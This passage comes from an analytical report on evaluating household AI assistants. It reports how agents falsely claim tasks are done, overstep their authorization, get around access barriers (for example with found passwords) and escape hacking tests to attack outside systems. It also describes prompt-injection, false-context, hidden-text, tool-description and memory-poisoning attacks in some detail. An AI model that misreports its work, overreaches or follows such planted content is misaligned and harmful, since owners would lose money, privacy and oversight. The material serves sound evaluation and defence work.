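The best models therefore fail roughly four to five everyday tasks in ten under strict marking. That is far more than a household could tolerate, although some of those failures wouldn't matter to every user. One of Koc and colleagues' tasks was to choose a restaurant that everybody at a dinner could reach, afford and eat at. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they left out the names of the files that supported the choice, which the request had asked for. Somebody who just wants dinner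 would call those attempts successes, but an owner who needs to check a year of decisions might well want the file names.

Other choices make the assistants look more reliable than they are. When a run timed out or crashed, Huang and colleagues repeated it until one finished cleanly. This is reasonable for comparing models, but it leaves out crashes that could cause a household to miss a bill. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts system errors as failures, which seems the better rule for unattended work.

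The harness matters too, though less than the model. Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in OpenClaw and four other harnesses, and the harnesses' average pass rates differed by only about two percentage points. The difference could be much larger for a single model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, passed 65.3% of attempts in one harness and 55.4% in another. A company therefore can't rely on a model's published score and has to test the whole product it plans to release.

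Agents seem to have more trouble interpreting vague requests, such as "Keep my household bills low", than carrying out actions. The agents in *iPrefBench* scored up to 91.6% for completing actions, nearly twice the best score for full success, because they often did something competently that wasn't what that particular user wanted.

OpenAI found a similar weakness in its own models. Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026), in *LifeVal*, paid people to write 169 tasks that drew on their own ChatGPT histories. When a requirement depended on a fact supplied directly with the task, the model met the requirement 55.8% of the time. When the researchers put the same facts in old conversations instead, the rate fell to 41.5%. So if the owner mentioned in March that her mother's emergency alarm needs the landline, an assistant with access to that conversation may still cancel the line in June. *MyPCBench*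 (2026) argues that tests on empty computers can't show whether an assistant finds and uses such facts.

### False reports of completion

A failure does more damage if the assistant reports it as a success. An owner who reads "I couldn't cancel the old contract" can cancel it by phone, but one who reads "All done" may keep paying $62 a month until she checks her bank statement.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the actual state of simulated personal apps. Agents designed to announce when they had finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. The owner wants to know what share of success claims are false, which also depends on how often the assistant fails. If an assistant completes 90 of 100 tasks and claims success for 75.8% of the ten failures, its owner gets about 98 reports of success, of which nearly 8 are false. At the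 same rate, an assistant that completed only 50 tasks would make about 88 such claims, 38 of them false.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks* measured the share of false claims directly. On its altered websites, four of the six text-based agents declared completion in 99–100% of runs, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion less often, in about 65% of runs, but more than half of those runs had also failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return an item to Amazon, received a forged message that the return had gone through, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. False claims would presumably be much rarer in a household, because ordinary websites don't usually forge messages, but they do lose forms and show confirmation pages too early.

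An agent's claim to have finished is often true of only part of the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that fixed a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done." Similarly, a household assistant could write a correct cancellation letter, send it to an address the company no longer uses and report that the task is done.

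Training may be partly responsible. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that if developers reward work that looks complete and can't tell when it isn't, models may learn to make work look complete without finishing it. The paper doesn't test this explanation, though it notes that OpenAI blamed false claims by its older o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

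A tester can measure all this with little extra work by recording the assistant's closing message alongside the state of the accounts. Each run then counts as a success, an admitted failure or a false report of success. A plain success rate mixes the last two and can therefore penalize progress. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's failures were more often reports that it couldn't find or verify something, which lose marks but are much better for the user than a made-up answer. Limited trials should test whether assistants also invent facts once people are using them.

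### Knowing when it might be wrong

An assistant could also report how confident it is, so that the owner knows which work to check. Its confidence is calibrated if it is right on about 90% of the tasks where it reports 90% confidence. But an assistant that makes ten payments, gets nine right, and reports 90% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, and the owner still can't tell which payment to check. She also needs discrimination, meaning that the assistant reports lower confidence in the work it got wrong.

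The Brier score measures both. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. The assistant that gives every payment 90% scores 0.09. One that gave the nine good payments 95% and the bad one 30% would score about 0.011, and the owner would know which payment to check.

Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task. Calibration, which is how closely an agent's confidence matches its actual success rate, has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures, improved on the tau-bench tasks but not on the general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. If the same is true of errands, an owner can't yet safely check only the payments that the assistant marks as doubtful.

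### Changes of wording and website

People word requests differently from test writers, and differently from one time to the next. To measure the effect, a tester can reword each task several ways without changing its meaning ("stop my bills going up", "spend less on utilities") and divide the success rate on the reworded tasks by the rate on the originals. Rabanser and colleagues did this with five rewrites per task and found that many models were less accurate on the rewrites, although the latest models generally did somewhat better.

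The same models that had trouble with synonyms coped well when a tool failed or returned its data in a different format, though these technical changes were fairly mild. Agents often failed on the deliberately altered websites, so a test for a household assistant should include pages with moved buttons, changed prices and misleading confirmation messages.

Websites also change after the assistant has finished. Huang and colleagues re-marked a fixed set of answers against the live web, and the average score fell from 69% to 61% in 30 days because prices and availability had changed. An assistant that researches broadband deals overnight therefore needs to check the price again before signing up.

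### Scoring the severity of failures

Evaluations need to grade ordinary failures by severity as well as count them, just as they do for successful attacks. Rabanser and colleagues weight each broken rule at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to the severity of the violation. They multiply the share of tasks with a broken rule by the average severity, and they keep the result out of their overall reliability score so that good performance elsewhere can't hide it. Recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation in every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a concern for anyone giving an assistant access to a payment card.

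The grade should cover the whole run, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends, because an agent's reliability depends on how it acts throughout a task. An agent in *OSWorld 2.0* noticed that its computer had only 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. A test that checked only the finished audio would have missed the full disk. Some side effects are over-reach, which needs separate tests.

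### Faulty tests and graders

An earlier review found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original tau-bench, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Agents were more accurate on those tasks and also looked better calibrated, because confident agents that were correct were no longer marked wrong due to errors in the answer key.

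A faulty task can look exactly like one the assistant can't do. The assistant that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and never at the tenth might be perfect, and the tenth answer key wrong. Somebody should therefore work through every task that no model passes. Wrong passes are harder to notice because nobody complains about them. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route, where a grader that checked only the stops would also accept a driving route. To find such gaps, its team had two people complete each task and then looked at how several AI agents had tried it.

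Open-ended work usually needs a judge, and most tests now use another language model, whose marks can be about as consistent as a person's. Huang and colleagues compared their model judge with two human markers using kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.63 between the model and the humans, and 0.64 between the two humans. That level of agreement is good enough for ranking models, but it also means that people often disagree about whether the work was satisfactory.

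Model judges have weaknesses too. In Koc and colleagues' test, GPT-6.1 Sol was both the judge and a contestant, and it finished within about a percentage point of first place. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that judges tend to take a confident closing message as evidence of success, so they are weakest at catching the false reports that matter most to an absent owner. A program should check whatever it can directly, such as a bank balance or a contract, and the judge should mark only the rest, such as whether a letter was polite. In *OSWorld 2.0*, model judges account for only 11.5% of the marks.

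Grading errors also limit the reliability a test can measure. If the grader wrongly fails 2% of good runs, a flawless assistant will score about 98%, so the test can't confirm that it fails less than once in a thousand tasks. A provider that needs to show such a low failure rate will have to check by hand every run marked as a failure, along with a good sample of those marked as passes.

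## Testing whether the assistant stays within its authorization

An assistant can finish every task in a reliability test and still do things its owner never allowed. Suppose the owner writes, "I have $100 for a new router. What's out there?" and the assistant orders a good one for $80. The router works and is within budget, but the owner hadn't decided to buy anything. The assistant would still pass a test that checked only whether a suitable router arrived.

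Over-reach therefore needs a separate score. It may not decline as models improve, because a more capable assistant can find more ways to finish a job, including some its owner would have ruled out if she had thought of them.

### Why assistants over-reach

Vague goals are the most obvious reason an assistant exceeds its authorization. "Keep my household bills low" leaves the limits unstated, so the assistant has to guess them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model that runs dots, attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to the model's eagerness to finish and its habit of treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. That habit would be risky in a household, where the owner explicitly prohibits almost nothing.

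Permissions are also often broader than the task. An owner who connects her email so that the assistant can read her bills also gives it access to any passwords people have emailed her. The assistant can also widen permissions itself. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to repair failing code checks. Astra allowed the helper to take every action available in the connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions. A household assistant might similarly set up a monthly check of the bills and give it permission to pay them.

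Training can make an assistant more likely to exceed its authorization. If developers base rewards only on whether the task was finished, a model gets as much reward for taking a forbidden shortcut as for taking the permitted route, and more than it would for stopping to ask. OpenAI says it penalizes unauthorized actions in training, but it can only penalize the ones it detects.

Finally, an assistant that meets an obstacle may try to get around it. Suppose the broadband account is in the husband's name and the website refuses the change. The assistant could report this to the owner, or it could find the husband's password in an old email and log in as him. OpenAI tested how models behave just after they meet a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes,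 and OpenAI had switched off the product's other safeguards.

Astra did better when the refusal was explicit. In another test, a second model blocked an action and told the agent not to attempt anything similar. Astra never tried to get past the block, while Sol did in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating nearly the same command. The tests used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a household assistant will mostly encounter unexplained error messages rather than explicit refusals.

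### Writing the authorization down

The tester should decide what the assistant may read, do and spend before running any tests, because it is easy to excuse an action after it has turned out well. Tom's Guide suggests several rules that a tester could easily forget: a free trial needs the same approval as a purchase, permission to send one message doesn't cover the next, and a request to look something up once isn't permission to monitor it indefinitely.

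In most tests, the assistant should get only the short request and the ordinary contents of the inbox, since real owners won't write a full document. The scorers should still work from the document. The tester can then repeat the tasks with the limits stated in the request to measure how much the assistant depends on being told them.

People will disagree about some of the limits, so several ordinary users should independently label each action as authorized or not before the test. If they disagree about an action, the assistant should ask before taking it, and the tester should score those tasks separately.

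### Building the tasks

A useful test task has a short route that exceeds the assistant's authorization and a slower one that stays within it. OpenAI's office tests follow this pattern. They include ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but there is always a safe way to finish. The tester also needs some tasks with no permitted solution, where the assistant should stop and explain why.

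The fake household should contain things the assistant doesn't need but might realistically misuse, such as the husband's password, a folder of medical letters and a payment card saved on a shop's website. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet require the user's approval and a biometric check, but Tom's Guide points out that a dot can also make approved purchases with cards that shops have already saved.

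Each task then needs a matched version in which the same action is allowed:

| Action | Not allowed | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Order an $80 router | "I have $100 for a router. What's out there?" | "Buy me a router for up to $100." |
| Log in as the husband | His password is in an old email | He has given the assistant his login for this job |
| Sign a two-year contract | The owner has asked for a comparison | She has agreed to contracts of up to two years |
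| Send a complaint to the water company | She has asked for a draft | She has approved the wording and the recipient |

An assistant has over-reached if it acts in a case from the "not allowed" column. Refusing or asking in a case from the "allowed" column is also an error, called over-asking.

The scorer should check every action in the log as well as the final result. If the assistant opened the medical letters while searching for a customer number, it overreached, even if it completed the broadband switch perfectly. Failed attempts count too, because an assistant that tried to buy the router and had the card declined will probably try again elsewhere. OpenAI grades severity from 0 to 4, and reserves level 3 for behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Recording whether the assistant admits what it did in its closing message would also help.

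The household has to be convincing because a model that suspects a test may behave unusually well. Apollo Research, an outside group, tested Astra for deception and sabotage and found that the model voiced such suspicions in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

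Tests of single tasks may also miss over-reach that builds up over time. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in one persistent workspace, where the limits often changed without the user announcing it. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one job into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with seven tasks and 19.7% of runs with twelve. If every task carried the same independent risk, the rate would have risen to only about 14%, so a longer history may make over-reach more likely, although the difference could be chance. Giving the model an explicit budget for reasoning improved the twelve-task result. OpenAI found no severe violations in either series.

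Dots handled announced changes better. OpenAI altered the permissions or scope partway through 49 other tasks, and dots responded correctly in 45, including all 17 with an explicit permission change. The limits in the remaining four were somewhat ambiguous. An owner who gives the assistant a standing goal should therefore probably restate her limits from time to time, and a tester should measure how long the assistant keeps to them.

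### Asking too often

An assistant that asked before every action would never exceed its authorization, but it would save its owner little work. Needless questions also train people to approve requests without reading them. Notifications can be excessive too, such as Tom's Guide's example of an alert each time a laptop's price drops by $2.

The two error rates have to be reported together, and they apply to very different numbers of actions. Suppose an assistant considers 1,000 actions a year, 950 of them allowed and 50 forbidden. A cautious assistant that takes 2% of the forbidden actions and asks needlessly about 30% of the allowed ones over-reaches once and asks 285 needless questions. A bolder one, with rates of 6% and 2%, over-reaches three times and asks 19 needless questions. Most owners would prefer the bolder assistant if the over-reaches were small purchases, and the cautious one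 if any of them could empty the savings account.

OpenAI used a similar pair of measures for the separate model that reviews a dot's riskier actions. Its researchers edited real sessions from employees' dots so that an action was no longer allowed, for instance by deleting the user's permission. They made 30 such cases in each of six categories and measured how many the reviewer rejected. They also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often it refused ordinary work. The reviewer generally did well but was slightly weaker when the authorization was ambiguous. Some of the dots may have overstepped their authorization in the unedited sessions, so some of the refusals may have been correct. Matched tasks with known answers would distinguish correct refusals from needless ones.

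### Results from office work

OpenAI's simulated office tests come closest to household work, since they involve email, browsing and purchases. OpenAI ran the models with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default. The table gives the share of tests with each bad outcome:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
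|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy made a large difference to the older model, which suggests that much of its over-reach came from lacking clear rules for when to ask. Most of Astra's improvement came from the model itself rather than the policy. These figures cover only bad outcomes, so they don't show whether a model achieved a low rate by asking about everything.

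OpenAI made the tests deliberately difficult, so ordinary work should produce fewer violations. To estimate how many, it replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model and had a monitor grade the results. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at severity 3 or above, or about once per 1,600 tasks, and Sol 73 times. However, Astra searched for passwords and access keys more often than Sol, which is worrying in an assistant that reads people's mail.

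If household changes had the same flag rate as Astra's in coding, an owner whose assistant made ten changes a month would see a serious over-reach about once in 13 years, and a provider with 10 million such users would see about 750,000 a year. The coding rate may be a poor estimate for bills, though.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued without asking the user for permission and used outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. In some tests it also failed to report accurately what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). This combination is especially bad when the owner is away,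 because the assistant's own report may be the only way to learn that it exceeded its authorization.

The same model had become better at finishing difficult jobs. OpenAI calls giving up early "model laziness", and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it is difficult to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can become more capable while getting worse at staying within its authorization. A company that measured only completed tasks would have considered the new model an improvement.

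It is harder to say how much worse the model was, because the press accounts include no rates. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a little bit worse on a few of the evals" (CBS News).

### Out-of-scope actions in hacking tests

Some serious cases of over-reach have happened during tests of how well models can hack. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped one such test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, while trying to complete their assignment. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it the "most severe event we've seen", according to CBS News. That July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions directed at real people and organizations outside the exercise, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI found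 no evidence that these actions caused harm.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions over 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent left behind. The overall rate of about one run in twelve is therefore only a rough estimate, even for that exercise.

The conditions were unusual in that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, although other agents exceeded their authorization even when they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid targeting outsiders, because it had thought models with safety training would not need such instructions.

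AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in harmless simulations of a similar situation. When the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Stating a limit clearly can evidently prevent most overreach, but an owner can't list every limit that might matter when an assistant spends a year cutting bills.

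Astra tried to ask for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. This is probably the most useful detail for a household test, because the owner is often at work when the assistant has a question. The tester should leave some questions unanswered and reply to others with an automatic out-of-office message. An assistant that treats silence or an automated reply as approval isn't ready to work unsupervised.

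The percentages shouldn't be applied to household assistants. The hacking agents were supposed to break into things, often faced nearly impossible tasks and ran without some of the filters that customers get. Astra also often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and it is unclear how much this affected its behaviour. Anthropic found four incidents in its own hacking tests, in which a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet although the instructions described a simulation. When Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, it found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

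Even the ranking of models can change between tests. OpenAI planted an out-of-scope target in some very difficult hacking problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs while Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in its simulations. Since the two hacking tests ranked the models differently, neither can settle how a model will behave when handling somebody's bills. They do show that a capable model can go well past its limits in pursuit of an ordinary goal, even without an attacker, which is enough reason to test assistants for this behavior.

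### Sharing private data

An assistant has to share some private facts to manage its owner's bills. The broadband company needs the account number, and the electricity company may need to know that the owner's mother relies on an emergency alarm, but a price-comparison site needs neither. Whether it is appropriate to share a fact depends on who receives it and for what purpose, an idea the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity.

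A tester can build two matched tasks around it. In one, the owner asks the assistant to register the household for priority help during power cuts, and the form asks about medical equipment. In the other, a comparison site has an optional box for "anything else we should know". The assistant should mention the alarm only on the registration form. The scorer should count both leaks and needless omissions, and should check for paraphrases, since "she has been unwell" can reveal the sister's diagnosis without repeating any words from her email.

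In OpenAI's office tests, the confirmation policy cut Astra's unauthorized transactions but left its rate of sending out private data essentially unchanged, at about one test in 22. This may be because a purchase is easier to recognize as needing approval than a private detail in a routine email, though OpenAI didn't test this explanation. OpenAI also says that Astra had 74.7% fewer unintended outcomes than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on an internal business benchmark that includes exposing confidential information. Because that figure is relative, an owner can't use it to estimate how often Astra would leak her own letters.

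Users can also withdraw permission to use their data. Tom's Guide notes that disconnecting an app from a dot stops new access but doesn't erase data the dot has already retained, and that users can't currently delete individual memories. So the tester should let the assistant read the medical letters for a legitimate task, disconnect the account, and then check whether it mentions the illness in a job where doing so might win a discount.

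## How content the assistant reads can manipulate it

Manipulation, unlike over-reach, requires an attacker, someone outside the household who writes text that misleads the assistant. Anyone who knows the owner's email address can try this by sending a message, without breaking into an account.

### One email, from inbox to payment

Suppose a criminal sends the household an email that appears to come from its electricity company. The email offers $12 off this month's bill to customers who pay today on a new payment page, which the criminal controls.

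The mail service has the first chance to stop this, by rejecting mail with a forged sender address. But it will probably deliver the email if the criminal has registered a web address that resembles the company's.

At nine o'clock, the harness checks the inbox as scheduled and adds the email to the text it gives the model. It could instead have held back mail from unfamiliar senders, or passed the email through a detector, a separate program that scores text for signs of an attack.

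The model reads the offer alongside the goal of keeping bills low and decides to pay because a discount fits that goal. It could have compared the payment address with the one on last month's bill, or signed in to the company's real website to check the offer.

It then sends the harness a request to open the page and pay $140 by card. The harness could have limited payments to a list of approved payees, required the owner's approval, or enforced a lower spending cap. The card company could also have blocked the payment as unusual.

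That evening, the assistant reports that it has paid the electricity bill and saved $12. The owner could still dispute the payment if she remembers that the company normally takes the money automatically.

Any one of these checks might have been enough, but several could easily fail together, because an email that fools the model may also fool the owner when the assistant asks her to approve the payment. The list of approved payees still blocks the criminal's page, however convincing the email is.

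OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar attack on the agent in the company's web browser. OpenAI's automated testing program planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked for an out-of-office reply and never mentioned the email, but the agent came across it and resigned on the user's behalf.

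### Planted instructions and false context

The electricity email contains false claims that would make paying sensible if they were true. Unlike the resignation email, it contains no instructions for the agent, so a filter that removed every hidden command from the inbox would leave it unchanged.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) expect attackers to rely more on false context as models get better at resisting obvious commands. They extend contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's idea that context determines whether sharing private information is appropriate, to the actions an assistant takes. An attacker can make a forbidden action look appropriate by lying about, for example, who sent a request or what the user has agreed to.

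To test whether detectors notice such lies, they generated 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in each pair differed in a single clause. One claimed authority, for instance that company policy had already authorized the user's email assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other made no such claim and might say only that an automated reply would be fine. Two Meta detectors then scored all 8,400 emails.

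The results use AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad email a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. Meta's older detector had 0.43 and its newer one 0.59, so neither did much better than chance here.

The test was harsh because the detectors were given only the emails, and whether a claim of authority is false depends on what the user has permitted. Two detectors from one company also can't represent the whole field, and the result doesn't show that they miss cruder attacks. But a detector that scanned the household's mail would have the same limitation, because an email about a discount can look the same whether or not the discount exists.

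Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then tried to make an email assistant send a reply when the user had asked only for a summary. The unrevised emails from the earlier experiment succeeded 0.67% of the time. An attacking model that rewrote its email after each failure succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, with three separate runs per scenario and up to 15 tries per run. It usually forged an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread, so that the assistant mistook the attacker's claim for the user's own words.

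Unlike a stranger, the attacking model was given the assistant's standing instructions and, after each try, a judge's feedback on which part of the deception had worked. The harm was also mild, since any unauthorized reply counted as a success. However, the best emails written to fool Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. A criminal could therefore practise on their own copy of an assistant and send the victim only the finished email.

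### Hidden text, tools and add-on skills

An attacker can hide text from people in web pages and files by making it white on a white background, or by putting it in comments in a page's code or in a file's description fields, which most readers never open. The harness often converts a page to plain text before the model reads it, and the conversion can remove the signs that a passage was hidden.

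For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) collected injections from real websites and ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized web pages. When the pages were given as plain text, models followed the planted instructions in up to 8% of trials, and smaller models followed them most often. When the pages kept their structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

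Tool descriptions can also manipulate the assistant. The harness gives the model a description of each tool, and when an outside company makes the connection, it usually writes the description too. A dishonest company could write that every search for a cheaper tariff must include the customer's account number. The model would read this in every session where the tool was available, even if it never used the tool. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) includes tools as well as data among the places where attackers can inject instructions.

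An add-on skill is a file of written directions for a particular job, such as submitting meter readings. Filtering instructions out of a skill makes no sense, because a skill consists of them. As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out, a defence that strictly separated instructions from data would break skills and memory. A household that installs a skill from a public collection has to trust the skill's author, much as it would when installing a program.

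### Assistants that learn from praise

Some assistants write their own skills from experience. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* that this can make them easier to manipulate, even if no attacker interferes with the learning.

The study used OpenClaw and a simulated user. In the learning phase, the user asked the assistant to read a file or message and complete the task described in it, then thanked the assistant for doing so. In the test phase, the user asked only for a report or summary, but the new material the assistant read contained a similar task inserted by an outsider. The assistant learned either by writing skills for itself or through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that it repeats rewarded behaviour.

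Learned skills raised the average attack success rate by 14.0 to 48.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and reinforcement learning raised it by 3.0 to 39.3 points. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the rate rose from 4.7% to 53.5% after 12 conversations per task.

The assistants had apparently learned to carry out tasks they found in files, but not that they needed the user's permission. Wang and colleagues checked this with a different model, whose attack success rate on one task had risen from zero to 35.8%. Adding conversations in which the user praised the model for reading a file left the rate almost unchanged, at 35.0%. When the files in the added conversations contained a task and the user praised the model for not carrying it out, the rate fell to 5.8%.

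An owner could easily teach the risky lesson by forwarding a letter every week with the words "deal with this" and thanking the assistant afterwards. But the experiments were short and partly simulated, and the results varied a lot. One assistant wrote itself a skill with an instruction to check with the user, and it resisted all 40 attacks in that test. The big companies' assistants may also learn in other ways. Still, a provider can't assume that an assistant will resist manipulation as well after months of learning from its owner as it did at release.

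### Planted memories

An attacker can also plant false information in the assistant's memory that affects its advice later. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from Forcepoint, a security company. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption that contains a hidden paragraph naming one company as the official emergency booking service. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that company. The scenario is an illustration, but it would transfer easily to household tasks. A comparison site could plant a note that the family prefers a certain energy supplier, and the assistant might act on it months later, when the contract comes up for renewal.

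For this attack to work, the assistant has to save the false memory, retrieve it at the right time and act on it. The attack's success rate is the product of the success rates of these three steps. If the first two steps each work 90% of the time and the last works 70% of the time, the attack succeeds in about 57% of attempts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7).

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured all three steps. The 99.8% rate they report for GPT-5.5 covers only the saving of false preferences and beliefs. For memories meant to change an assistant's actions, the whole attack succeeded in 3.0% to 66.0% of cases, depending on the model, when the later request was on a related subject, and in at most 5% when it was not. The low rate on unrelated requests does little to protect the household, because the attacker needs the false note about energy suppliers to work only when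 the assistant is choosing a supplier.

Whether an assistant saves a memory also depends on the type of memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5% of the memories meant to change its actions, but 64.2% of those about the user's preferences, beliefs and similar details. A false preference for one supplier may therefore be easier to plant than a rule about where to send files.

Email may be an especially good way to plant a false memory in an assistant. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write emails that do this by having it practise on an imitation assistant. Each attack was then limited to one email. An attack succeeded only if it planted the memory, kept the assistant from mentioning it to the user, and changed the assistant's behaviour in a later session. Attacks succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4%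 on an assistant built with Anthropic's Claude Code tools and Sonnet 4.6.

A user who isn't watching has little chance of noticing the attack. Zhang and colleagues explain that an assistant checking the inbox in the background often contacts its user only when it finds something urgent, and that few people read the memory files. Deleting the email doesn't delete the memory. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes a version of the attack in which a planted rule leaks personal information as a side effect of later jobs, such as creating a calendar event. The user still gets the event, so nothing seems wrong.

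Some models are much harder to manipulate when told not to save memories from outside content. But when Pulipaka and colleagues let the attacker adapt to their best set of such instructions, the attacker's success rate at planting false preferences and beliefs in the model Kimi K2.6 rose from 6.2% to 64.6%. Forcepoint proposes that the software record where each memory came from and whether the user confirmed it, and hold back any new memory that contradicts an old one until the user chooses between them. This would catch a changed payment address, but not a false preference on a subject the user had never mentioned.

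### Other agents and persuasion over several turns

The household's assistant may negotiate with the broadband company's own AI agent, which gives that agent many chances to influence it. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, EACL 2026) tested 864 attacks in conversations between agents. An assistant with access to a user's private files dealt with an outside agent that sold travel, property or insurance. The outside agent did its normal job while trying to extract private information (611 attacks) or get the assistant to take an unwanted action (253 attacks).

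The attackers' requests sounded reasonable. In one, a property agent asked for details of family visits so that it could suggest the right guest room. The assistant needed to say only that the user wanted space for guests, but the agent was trying to find out who visited, from where and how often. Attackers usually made such requests two or three turns into the conversation, after some useful work, and often presented them as standard procedure.

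Gomaa and colleagues report that, across seven models, the newest from 2025, privacy attacks succeeded 37% to 88% of the time and security attacks 2% to 60%. These ranges combine results for travel alone with results for all three subjects. On travel alone, privacy attacks succeeded 27.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 88.5% against GPT-5.

More capable models tended to leak more, perhaps because they made fuller use of the user's files. But more useful models don't necessarily take more unwanted actions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 completed their tasks about equally well, but security attacks succeeded 60.4% of the time against GPT-5 and only 10.7% of the time against Sonnet 4. These results may not hold for newer models.

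In the insurance tests, some users asked to spend less without losing benefits, much like the household's owner. Attacks that tried to make GPT-5 do things like cancel the user's existing plans succeeded about 82% of the time in those tests, compared with 58% in travel and 67% in property. The samples were small, and the insurance figure has a margin of error of about 17 points. Still, a vague goal may make a harmful cancellation easier to justify, since cancelling a policy does reduce spending.

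Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested persuasion without false evidence. They told their attacking model not to forge quotations or claim that the user had agreed, and to use arguments instead, such as that a delay would hurt the user. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2, but the attacker often broke the rules by implying that the user had consented, so the figure doesn't measure persuasion alone.

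Assistants can also treat permission for one request as permission for another in the same message. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do a job it was allowed to do and to send an outsider a message the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2 still sent the message in 12% of scenarios, and the other two never did. An attacker could use the same weakness by adding a harmful request to a routine one, although nobody was trying to deceive the assistants in these scenarios.

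### Attempts in the wild

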